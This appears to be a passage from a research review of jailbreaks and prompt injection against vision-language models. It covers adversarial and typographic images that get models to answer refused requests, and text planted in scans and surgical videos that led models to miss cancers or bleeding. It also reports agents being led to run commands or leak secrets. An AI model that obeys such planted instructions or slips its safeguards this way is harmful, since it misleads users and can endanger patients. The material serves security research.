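Every image raised the rate on every model. The largest transfer effect was between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share a language model. On LLaVA, the best defended of the three, images made on the other two models roughly doubled a low rate. These figures are somewhat higher than a typical image would produce, because Qi and colleagues reported the strongest of four images for each pair of models.

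The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Qi's classifier counts swearing alone as toxic. With the strongest image on MiniGPT-4, it flagged 49.6 per cent of the continuations for profanity and only 6.6 per cent for threats. By this measure, a useless answer that contains swearing would count as a success, while polite and accurate instructions for a crime might be classed as harmless. Schaeffer and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it was useful for the harmful purpose.

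An image might therefore make an unfamiliar model's tone cruder without getting it to help with anything dangerous. The rise from 9.2 to 17.9 per cent is evidence only of the change in tone.

In another 2024 paper, Niu and colleagues reported image jailbreaks that transferred to several open models, a result that Schaeffer and colleagues disputed. Niu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with any of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense could count. They also gave no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues typed the request from the paper's example of a transferred jailbreak on LLaVA, without the picture, they got almost the same answer. The reported success rate on LLaVA, about 25 per cent, was also close to what Schaeffer's group had measured on its own models with no attack.

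### Closed models in 2025 and 2026

Jain and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from integrity attacks, in which the user asks something harmless and the model answers wrongly, for example by describing an object that is not in the picture. There is much stronger evidence that integrity attacks transfer to commercial models than that jailbreaks do.

Altered images have worked on models an attacker cannot inspect since 2023, when researchers got Google's Bard to misdescribe pictures they had altered using other models. Some attacks of this general type require access only to a public vision encoder, not to the language model behind it.

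Recent models still make such mistakes. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests altered photographs on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web pages, and gives further examples with GPT-5.5. Three models described an altered photograph of a pizza in terms of elephants and their surroundings, and an altered photograph of a dog in terms of tools. In another case, descriptions of a bird shifted towards scissors and metal. These selected examples, none of which involves a refusal, show that such errors happen but not how often.

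One reason misdescription transfers more easily than compliance with harmful requests may be that different encoders must represent an elephant in roughly similar ways. An attacker can move a picture towards features that many models recognise. No comparable shared features represent "answer this harmful request". This explanation is an inference from the pattern of results, and nobody has yet tested it directly on closed models.

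For refusals, the evidence is thinner. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report images that do transfer, both to other open models and, more weakly, to commercial ones. Their commercial results, in per cent of requests answered harmfully, were:

| Model | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
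| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Average | 20.0 | 32.3 |

The increase is modest, and these are small or older models, not their makers' strongest. The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, which would make Claude's rise from 6 to 16 per cent a difference of five requests. Cui and colleagues also left the most harmful requests out of this test.

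On open models the effect was larger. With one set of harmful requests, the average success rate on five models other than the attacked one rose from 40.6 to 71.1 per cent, and with another set it rose from 6.0 to 52.2 per cent. This is the strongest counterexample to the 2024 result from Schaeffer and colleagues, although it doesn't overturn that result for the methods they tried. With the first set of requests, an older attack that combines an altered image with altered text reached 97.8 per cent on the model it was made for, but averaged 20.0 per cent on the other five, about half their rate with no attack.

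*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models with attacks prepared on open models. Six closed models were sent 1,100 examples of each type of attack. Attacks that altered both the picture and the accompanying text succeeded on 7.9 per cent of attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, 15.9 with GPT-5.4, 38.4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38.7 with Claude Opus 4.8, 43.6 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 49.1 with GPT-5.5.

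Those rates are high enough to show that attacks prepared on open models can still work on closed ones. It is unclear how much the altered pixels contributed, because the attacks also changed the text and the comparison does not include the same requests without an attack. A success rate of 49.1 per cent could come mostly from the wording, or from requests that GPT-5.5 would have answered anyway.

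An automatic classifier judged the answers, and Gallivanone and colleagues acknowledge that it produces both false positives and false negatives. They add that recent models seldom comply fully and directly, and more often include harmful material in a longer answer with harmless context. The scoring also counts an empty reply as a failed attack, which favors the Claude models because they returned empty replies much more often than the others.

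Newer versions were not reliably more resistant. The attack succeeded about three times as often on GPT-5.5 as on GPT-5.4, and more than five times as often on Claude Opus 4.7 as on Opus 4.6. On Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, it succeeded 22.0 per cent of the time, a lower rate than on four of the six closed models. Attacks that place written text in the picture mostly succeeded more often than this one, and they don't require access to any model's weights.

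There is good evidence that altered pixels can make current commercial models misdescribe a picture, but it is not yet clear whether pixels alone can make the largest ones answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Settling this would require sending the same harmful requests, worded identically, with an unaltered picture and with an altered one, and judging whether the answers are of any use.

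### A warning about small business models

FIU (2026), the news site of Florida International University, reported in June that altered images could get past the safeguards of the kind of small models businesses use for accounting or customer service. In research by Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia, it said, such images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses.

The article names BLIP-2, an open research model from 2023 that it describes as "used by researchers and developers". The underlying paper, *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025), also covers MiniGPT-4. The researchers had the weights of both models and computed the images directly on the model under attack. The results are therefore white-box evidence and don't show whether the images transfer to other models.

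The main test again measured toxic continuations. The share of toxic answers rose from 33.7 to 69.2 per cent on BLIP-2 and from 28.0 to 66.4 per cent on MiniGPT-4. An existing method had already reached 64.0 per cent on BLIP-2, so most of the increase does not depend on the new technique. The article reports that in a separate test on road traffic, an altered picture of a stoplight led the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. GPT-5 judged the answers in that test but was not a target.

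Mia and Amini's own measurements give reason to doubt that the changes are imperceptible, as they call them, or microscopic, as the article does. On a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means two pictures are identical, the altered picture scored 0.474. A picture with changes of up to 16/255 per colour value scored 0.598, and one with changes of up to 32/255 scored 0.313.

The warning is still reasonable for a business that runs an unmodified open model, because the attacker has the same weights and doesn't need an attack that transfers from another model. If the business has trained the model further on its own data, it is uncertain how much protection this gives. Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra training made the altered images less effective but did not always stop them from working. Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of one small language model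 kept nearly the same internal vectors, and that attacks on those vectors transferred easily between versions.

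## Requests refused as typed text but answered when shown in a picture

A typographic image is a picture of written text. Making one requires no access to the model's weights and no computed pixel changes, so anyone who can upload a picture to a commercial service can try one. According to the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues, models built on safety-trained language models usually reject typed harmful instructions but "directly obey corresponding visual instructions".

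The proposed explanation is that these models learned to read text in pictures but learned to refuse mainly from typed requests. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) argue that training aligned visual vectors with the language model's vectors in meaning but not in safety.

If so, moving a request into a picture should raise compliance most in models that refuse the typed version, and little in models that already answer it.

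### Six open models of 2023

*FigStep* appeared in 2023 and at the AAAI conference in 2025. Its test set has 500 harmful questions on ten topics that the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta rule out. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the researchers checked them. Each model received the questions both in typed form and as pictures of text, with an innocuous typed request accompanying each picture. The success rates, in per cent, were:

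| Model | Typed | Pictured |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-1.5-7B | 57.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-1.5-13B | 45.4 | 88.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat-7B | 23.8 | 82.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| CogVLM | 8.2 | 87.0 |
| Average | 44.8 | 82.5 |

The three versions of MiniGPT-4 fit the prediction well. The version built on Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained hard to refuse, answered 23.8 per cent of the requests when they were typed and 82.6 per cent when they were shown in a picture. The version built on Vicuna-13B rarely refused typed requests, and its rate rose by less than two percentage points with pictures. Image training left MiniGPT-4's language model unchanged, so Llama-2 still had its refusal training, but the pictured requests bypassed it.

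CogVLM, another open model built on Vicuna, shows the largest rise, but its typed score is misleading. Gong and colleagues read its answers and found that it seldom refused and mostly had not understood the question. It often replied that the image contained no such information. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1 per cent for typed requests and 81.6 per cent for pictured ones, so the rise shrinks from about 38 points to about 30.

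The scoring also raises the success rates, because a pictured question counted as a success if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer. On a subset of 50 questions, a single attempt succeeded 82 per cent of the time on the larger LLaVA and about 60 per cent on CogVLM and the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4. People judged the answers in the main test. Scores from an automatic judge were lower on the same 50 questions, but pictured questions still scored 54 to 60 points higher than typed ones on all three models.

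The averages over ten topics include three on professional advice, where even the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4 answered 67.3 per cent of typed questions. On the other seven topics, it answered 5.1 per cent of questions when they were typed and 76.9 per cent when they were shown in pictures.

The most direct evidence comes from a smaller comparison on the same model. Gong and colleagues took the 150 questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which the model had answered in typed form. When the questions were shown as pictures, the model answered 82, 38 and 86 per cent of them respectively, or about 69 per cent overall. The altered-pixel attack of Qi and colleagues succeeded on 30, 6 and 10 per cent of the same questions, and the text attack of Zou and colleagues on 0, 10 and 10 per cent. Typographic images were therefore more effective than both attacks, although the attacks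 required more computation.

OpenAI's models showed the same effect, but it was smaller. On 50 questions, the attack's success rate rose from 18 to 34 per cent on GPT-4V and from 28 to 48 per cent on GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the limited effect on GPT-4V to a filter that reads text in images. A more elaborate version of the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time on GPT-4V and 62 per cent on GPT-4o.

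### The picture and the typed request

*FigStep* also includes a test that takes the attack apart. Gong and colleagues gave three of the models different parts of it, again on 50 questions, with these success rates in per cent:

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| All the text of the attack, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Picture without a typed request | 4 | 34 | 0 |
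| Picture of the question and a direct request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| Full attack | 92 | 90 | 82 |

The fourth row comes closest to testing whether a model will obey a harmful instruction simply because it appears in a picture, and its results contradict the survey's suggestion that it will. LLaVA answered 32 per cent of the typed questions but none of those shown in pictures. CogVLM also answered fewer questions when they were shown in pictures, and MiniGPT-4 answered only four more out of 50.

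The full attack worked because it combined the picture with a particular kind of typed request. For LLaVA, the wording alone raised the success rate from 32 to 60 per cent, and moving the harmful part into a picture added another 32 points. For MiniGPT-4, the wording added 12 points and the picture added 60. The picture helped only when paired with a suitable request, and its share of the total increase varied a lot between models.

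The attack also worked only if the model could read the text. When the text was shown in two other styles of picture, the automatic judge scored the success rate on MiniGPT-4 at 46 and 22 per cent, down from 72. LLaVA, which handled unusual writing better, fell only from 72 per cent to 68 and 64.

### Harmful and harmless requests inside the model

To find out why the pictures got past the refusals, Gong and colleagues wrote harmless counterparts to the 150 questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware. For each question, they recorded the vector in the language model's last layer. They plotted these vectors with t-SNE, a method that shows each vector as a point on a flat map and keeps similar ones close together where possible.

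In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when shown as pictures. The groups stayed separate when the researchers typed out all the text of the attack, so the shared wording around each question does not by itself explain the overlap.

This fits the idea that the models distinguished harmful from harmless requests in typed text but not in pictures. However, a flat map discards most of the information in the vectors, so groups that overlap on it may still be distinct in the model. The models must have retained what the pictured question was about, because they answered it. CogVLM also fits the idea less well, because its harmful and harmless questions overlapped in every format, including typed text. Later studies of internal representations use more direct methods than a map.

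### One phrase moved into a picture

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), some of whom later wrote the survey, tested a milder change in *MM-SafetyBench*. They left most of each request as typed text and moved only its key phrase into an image. The benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each question comes with three images: one shows the written phrase, one is a computer-generated picture of what the phrase names, and one combines the two. This makes 5,040 question-image pairs.

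The researchers tested 12 open models and published detailed results for three. Five of the 13 scenarios involve political topics or legal, financial and health advice. In these five, an answer could count as unsafe merely because the model expressed a political opinion or left out a disclaimer, and the models failed most of the time even without an image. The table therefore also gives averages for the other eight scenarios, calculated from the published rates for each. All figures are success rates in per cent.

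| Model and scenarios | Typed | Picture of the thing | Written phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, all 13 | 41.0 | 45.4 | 71.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, other eight | 11.4 | 16.1 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, all 13 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 72.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, other eight | 15.6 | 16.1 | 56.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, all 13 | 36.1 | 41.8 | 46.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, other eight | 0.7 | 6.5 | 17.3 |

In the eight more clearly harmful scenarios, an image of a written phrase raised LLaVA's rate of harmful answers by 40 points or more, while a picture of the same thing raised it by less than five. For LLaVA, the presence of words in the image mattered most. Liu and colleagues suggest that a relevant image engages the part of the model that received no safety training, while with an irrelevant image the language model still determines the answer. Relevance can't be the whole explanation, since the pictures were relevant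 too but had much less effect.

A separate trial with LLaVA-1.5 also makes it unlikely that just any image would have had the same effect. When the researchers attached an unrelated picture to typed questions about illegal activity, the model gave harmful answers 5.1 per cent of the time, about the same as without a picture.

Liu and colleagues warn against taking MiniGPT-4's low scores as evidence that it is much safer. Some models avoided harmful answers because they misread the image, could not follow the instruction, or described the picture when they should have refused. The researchers therefore also measured the refusal rate, the share of answers that open with a refusal. A good model would give few harmful answers and refuse often, but none of the 12 did both. LLaVA-1.5 seldom refused, while IDEFICS's answers were harmless because they were about something else.

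*VLSBench* (2024), a later benchmark paper, supports the idea that refusals depend on the form of the training examples. It reports that models whose safety training included images did better on *MM-SafetyBench* than models whose safety training used only typed text. It attributes the difference to a similar pattern in most *MM-SafetyBench* questions, which typed training data lacks. This suggests that training with images could help repair the weakness, but a model could also learn to refuse that pattern without getting better at spotting harm in pictures generally.

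### The same instruction, typed and pictured

Both 2023 studies compared a typed question without an image to a reworded request with one, so they changed more than one thing at a time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these changes in *MMJailBench*. They worded each of 272 harmful aims in six ways, for example as an academic question or a piece of fiction. They combined every wording with five kinds of relevant picture and presented the instruction once as typed text and once as writing in the image. This gave 16,320 inputs per model and 261,120 answers from 16 models.

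GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time and instructions shown in pictures 40.6 per cent, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the survey's claim. Typed instructions also succeeded more often in each of the 18 narrower categories of harm, by 6 to 12 percentage points.

A model that misreads a picture can look safe, as the 2023 results had shown. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 mark answers in which the model had failed to grasp the task, and calculated a second rate without them:

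$$\text{conditional success rate} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{all answers} - \text{misunderstood inputs}}$$

In *MMJailBench*, the models misunderstood 0.37 per cent of typed instructions and 4.14 per cent of pictured ones. Leaving these out gives attack success rates of 50.9 per cent for typed instructions and 42.3 per cent for pictured ones, so misunderstanding accounts for less than two points of the original ten-point gap. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) had already used a similar measure.

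The models differed far more from one another than this average suggests. The table gives each model's overall success rate, averaged over nine areas of harm, and the size of the gap between its typed and pictured results:

| Model | Overall success (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.64 | 50.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.80 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.50 | 34.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 51.64 | 19.9 |
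| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.84 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.85 | 13.6 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 53.36 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.02 | 9.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 72.22 | 8.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.12 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.61 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.17 | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.38 | 1.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 47.79 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.48 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96 | 0.8 |

Wang and colleagues published the size of each gap but not its direction, though some of the directions can be calculated. The 16 gaps add up to 212.5 points. Models complied more with typed instructions by 10.1 points on average, so the models that complied more with pictures can account for only about 25 points of the total. The three largest gaps are each bigger than 25 points, so those models must have complied more with typed instructions. Each of the other gaps is smaller than 25 points, so at least two models must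 have complied more with pictures.

Because every model received equal numbers of typed and pictured instructions, both rates can be estimated where it is known which is higher. The estimates are about two-thirds for typed instructions and one-sixth for pictured ones for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 53 and 19 per cent for Kimi K2.5, and 47 and 13 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Weak reading may still explain part of an individual model's gap, because the correction for misunderstood inputs pools all 16 models, and one or two that read poorly could be responsible for many of the failures.

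The test differs from the survey's claim in one important way. The claim is about requests that a model refuses when they are typed, whereas the models here answered half of the typed instructions, because all six wordings were designed to weaken refusals. Let $a$ be the share of instructions that a model refuses when typed but answers when pictured, and $b$ the share for which the reverse is true. Then

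$$\text{pictured success} - \text{typed success} = a - b$$

The overall difference of minus 10.1 points means that more requests got through only as typed text ($b$) than only as pictures ($a$), but $a$ may well have been above zero.

### Wording and signs of authority

Wording made a much bigger difference than the choice between typed and pictured instructions. Success rates for the most and least effective of the six wordings differed by more than 40 percentage points on average. With InternVL3-8B, success ranged from 0.07 to 88.42 per cent depending on how the researchers worded the same aims. A comparison of six options will usually show a wider range than a comparison of two, but that can hardly explain a difference of this size. The result also agrees with *FigStep*'s earlier finding that the picture achieved little without the right request.

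The content of the picture mattered too, though less. Without an image, instructions succeeded 34.8 per cent of the time. Blank images, random noise and nature photographs raised this by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Relevant pictures raised it by at least 8.5 points. Those that suggested authority raised it most, by 13.0 points for an authorization document and 10.5 for an identity credential.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models may rely too much on apparent legitimacy. The averages support this, but most of the effect came from having any relevant picture. An authorization document added only 4.5 points more than a picture of something dangerous did. But Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.1V-9B complied less when shown an authorization document than when shown any other relevant picture.

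GPT-5 was both the judge and the model with the lowest success rate, so its judgments may have been biased in its own favor. Human experts agreed closely with its harmfulness scores, and the overall success rate based on its judgments differed from theirs by only 0.3 points. Its judgments about whether a model had understood the task were somewhat less reliable.

### Plain requests to newer models

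Tests without elaborate wording match the original claim more closely. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests. The models received each request either as typed text or as a picture of that text with a neutral typed instruction. In another condition, they received the same instruction with a picture of a harmful scene. The table shows refusal rates in per cent, so here a higher number means a safer result.

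| Model | Typed request | Pictured text | Harmful scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
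| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

On average, refusals fell from 92.6 per cent for typed requests to 87.5 per cent for pictured text. Eight of the ten models refused pictured text less often, but for five of those eight the difference was less than five percentage points. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the largest drop, 17.5 points, and it also refused typed requests least often. By contrast, in 2023 the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4 was good at refusing typed requests but refused far less often when the request was in a picture.

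All ten models refused more often when the picture contained harmful text than when it showed a harmful scene. In *MM-SafetyBench*, written phrases had been the more effective attack. Li and colleagues think that harmful words in an image now trigger the same refusals as typed words. Responses to harmless questions support this, since eight of the ten models refused an unrelated harmless question more often when it came with a picture of harmful text than with a picture of a harmful scene.

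Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused in typed form, so the set contains requests that are easy to recognise as harmful. Models may be less consistent on borderline requests. The researchers took one answer per input, while *FigStep* allowed five attempts.

The best comparison for commercial models comes from *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 200 harmful requests, both typed and pictured. Refusal rates for five of the models differed by at most four percentage points between the two forms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93 per cent of typed requests and 96 per cent of pictured ones. The figures were 92 and 94 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 92 and 96 for Gemini 3 Flash, 99 and 96 for Qwen2.5-Omni, and 97 for both forms with Qwen3-Omni. GPT-4o's rate fell from 96 to 71 per cent, but it never fully complied with a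 pictured request, and *MUSE* did not count replies with no usable content as refusals.

*MUSE* also tested longer conversations in which an attacking model kept adapting its requests. In some, the requests switched form from turn to turn, between text and images for GPT-4o and Claude, and among text, images, audio and video for the other models. Across 24 comparisons, switching form never reliably made the attacks more successful, and in six it made them less successful.

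Images designed as attacks can still succeed more often than plain pictures of text. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) found that plain typed requests rarely succeeded on most of the five models they tested, while purpose-built images raised the success rate substantially.

Such comparisons need a control for the presence of an image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attaching an empty picture makes some models refuse less and others refuse more. The blank images in *MMJailBench* raised success by only 2.2 points on average, but that average could include larger shifts in opposite directions. The main results of *FigStep* and *MM-SafetyBench* have no such control, so part of the rise they report could come from adding any image at all. This is unlikely for LLaVA-1.5, which gave few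 harmful answers with unrelated pictures.

### What remains of the claim

The survey's claim was largely right about the open models of 2023. The Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4 answered more than two-thirds of a set of questions when they were shown in pictures, but none when they were typed. Even those models did not follow every instruction shown in a picture, though, and the attack also included the typed request sent with it.

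Most of the models from 2025 and 2026 in these tests refuse a plainly harmful request about as often in a picture as in typed text, and several refuse the picture more often, so the claim no longer holds for multimodal models in general. *MMJailBench* found that requests worded to get around refusals worked better on average when typed than when shown in a picture. The exceptions, which refuse less often when the request is in a picture, are mostly small open models such as Qwen3-VL-2B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. *Text2VLM* likewise found that open models refused less when key words were in a picture.

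Later evidence has supported the proposed mechanism better than the prediction. If models learn to refuse harmful requests only in the kinds of input their safety training included, adding pictures to that training should close the gap, and the results in *VLSBench* suggest that it does. Better reading of text in pictures could also close the gap if it makes the model's internal representations of pictured words more like those of typed words. The newer results fit both explanations, and distinguishing them would require comparing models that differ only in whether their safety training included pictures of text.

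Even when a model refuses typed requests and pictured requests at similar rates, a user may get an answer to a refused request by switching forms. A model that refuses 95 per cent of requests in each form can still answer different ones in each. None of the 2026 studies reports how many requests a model refused as typed text but answered as pictures. These refusal rates also do not measure the separate risk of instructions planted by a third party.

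## Instructions planted in pictures by a third party

A third party who plants an instruction in a picture, unlike someone attempting a jailbreak, may request something ordinary, so a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to the danger. A doctor could reasonably tell a model to write a report describing a healthy liver, perhaps as a teaching example. The same request is dangerous if a stranger has written it on a patient's scan and the model follows it when the doctor expects a description of that scan.

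People photograph letters, forms and error messages because they want the model to read them and sometimes to do what they say, so ignoring all writing in pictures would not be a solution. The model has to determine who wrote the text and whether that person has any authority over the task.

Unlike a jailbreaker, a third party usually can't see the answer, can't try again with better wording and doesn't know what the user will ask. Bailey and colleagues therefore tested their altered images on questions that weren't used to make them. These disadvantages shrink when the task is predictable, for example when a hospital sends every scan to a model with the same request, or when a coding assistant reads the same files before each job.

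### From a picture to an action

The untrusted picture may come from a web page, an email attachment or a shared folder. Sometimes the software makes the picture itself, as when a browser assistant takes a screenshot of a page that contains other people's text. The picture enters the same sequence as the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give the developer's instructions and the user's request priority over the picture, but the model's computation doesn't enforce that priority, so a picture can still override the user's request.

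A chatbot that follows an instruction planted in a picture gives a wrong answer, which the user can at least compare with the picture. An agent, a model that operates other software, may instead produce a command that runs before anyone has read it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), which studies text aimed at AI systems on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists four things planted instructions can make an agent do: run commands, change its verdict on someone's code, modify the code, or send out secrets. Some of these agents run inside automated workflows that hold access keys, so a stranger who plants an instruction can gain whatever permissions the agent has.

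Browser assistants have a similar weakness. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison reports findings from the security team at Brave, a browser company, about Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers. The team calls injection "a systemic challenge" for AI browsers and warns that if a user is signed in to a bank or email account, asking the browser to summarize a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data.

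### False labels and commands

Writing in pictures misled models even before they could converse. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, whose vision encoder LLaVA later used, classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP only matches images with captions, so it treated the label as evidence of what the picture showed, not as a command.

GPT-4V could also follow instructions written in pictures. Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, praised the new model but warned that it brought "a whole new set of vectors for prompt injection attacks". When he showed it a photograph of a pumpkin-weighing contest, it named the event and described a board of results. This ability to read signs was useful, but it also exposed the model to text meant to redirect it. In a demonstration from the same month, GPT-4V responded to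 a picture that looked blank to people by mentioning a sale at a cosmetics shop.

False labels and planted commands need different remedies. A model that followed instructions only from its user would ignore the command in the blank picture, but it could still misidentify the apple because of its label.

### Cancer images with a planted instruction

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, measured how often a planted instruction made a model overlook a tumour. They collected images from 18 patients whose cancers looked highly suspicious and had been confirmed by tissue analysis. Nine were liver images, three each from CT, MRI and ultrasound. The others were three photographs of melanomas, three endoscopic images of gastrointestinal cancers and three stained tissue samples. They gave the model each image with a request to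 describe it and a template for the answer.

The planted text was an instruction to call the organ healthy. The researchers typed it alongside the image, wrote it in the image itself, or wrote it in another image that the model received just before. They ran each query three times, and a physician judged whether the answer missed the cancer. An answer did not count as a miss if the model refused to give false information or disclosed that it had ignored the abnormality as instructed.

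The researchers ran the tests between June and September 2024. They included only models that could name the organ at least half the time, and they dropped Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images. The results for the remaining four, in per cent, were:

| Model | Organ identified | Cancer missed, no planted text | Cancer missed, planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59 | 35 | 70 |
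| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 74 | 41 | 92 |

The rise was statistically significant for every model. GPT-4o missed fewer cancers than Reka Core without the planted text but almost as many with it, so being good at the task gave little protection. The last column covers 162 answers each for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 104 for Reka Core and 81 for Claude 3 Opus.

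That column also combines all three ways of delivering the instruction, so it doesn't measure text in images alone. Typed text and text in the image itself were harmful in almost all cases, though less so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text in the preceding image did less harm, and Clusmann and colleagues suggest this is because the models' safeguards were more likely to catch the instruction once the model had written it out.

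Planted text that a person would easily overlook worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It worked less well on the Claude models, where miss rates fell from 69 per cent with conspicuous text to 14 per cent with the less visible text for Claude 3 Opus, and from 58 to 33 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus missed 35 per cent of cancers even without planted text, so it probably could not read the less visible version. If so, a successor that reads images better could be more vulnerable to it.

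The attack worked on every type of image for which the paper gives an average. The share of cancers missed rose by 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy, 49 for MRI, 58 for CT and 61 for tissue samples. Each type had only three patients, so the differences between types are uncertain, and only the one between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant.

Clusmann and colleagues then tried three countermeasures. They added a reminder to follow high ethical standards, had a second copy of the model check the first answer and look for malicious content, and combined the two. None of these helped with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut the attack's success rate from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent, or from about 35 to 15 of 54 cases.

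The researchers credit Anthropic's alignment training for this improvement. The reminder did not mention where instructions should come from, so it probably worked by making the model less willing to hide a tumour. If so, it would be less effective against an instruction whose harm is harder to recognise, such as one to recommend a particular brand of scanner.

The study gives strong evidence that these models followed planted text, but weaker evidence about the danger to patients. Even without an attack, the models missed between 17 and 41 per cent of the cancers, so they were not fit to make diagnoses unsupervised. All 18 images contained an obvious cancer, which a doctor who looked at the image would probably have seen. The attacker would also need access to the image before it was given to the model, for instance at an outside imaging centre or through a malicious browser extension. An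 attacker with that access could alter the scan itself, though making a convincing forgery takes more skill than adding a sentence.

### False captions in surgical video

Two members of the oncology team, Jan Clusmann and Jakob Nikolas Kather, also took part in a study of newer models. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used 100 short videos of operations and endoscopies and eight kinds of task, such as spotting a surgical sponge left in view or recognising the stage of an operation. They placed misleading text either in the typed prompt or in the video, where it appeared briefly near the start or end, for part of the clip, or throughout. The models' accuracy, in per cent, was:

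| Model | No attack | Typed text | Start of video | End of video | Part of video | Whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 71 | 73 | 54 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 61 | 57 | 29 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 44 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 39 | 59 | 26 | 16 |

For every model, text shown throughout the video had nearly the same effect as typed text, differing by at most five points. Jailbreak tests mainly measure whether a model complies more with pictured text than with typed text, but an injection attack doesn't need that advantage. If planted text affects a model about equally in both forms, the attacker can use whichever form reaches it.

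Not all newer models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more of its accuracy than Gemini 1.5 Pro and sometimes warned the user about inconsistent text in the video. But the accuracy of o4-mini-high, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, fell to 24 per cent.

The researchers looked more closely at bleeding, using ten clips that showed it and ten that did not. When text in the video falsely stated that there was no bleeding, accuracy on the bleeding clips fell from 100 to 77 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 100 to 57 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 80 to 50 for o4-mini-high and from 100 to 42 for Qwen2.5-VL. Text falsely stating that there was bleeding also lowered the models' accuracy on the other ten clips, from 70 to 3 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL but only from 90 to 67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ten clips in each group, the figures are rough, but the drops are large.

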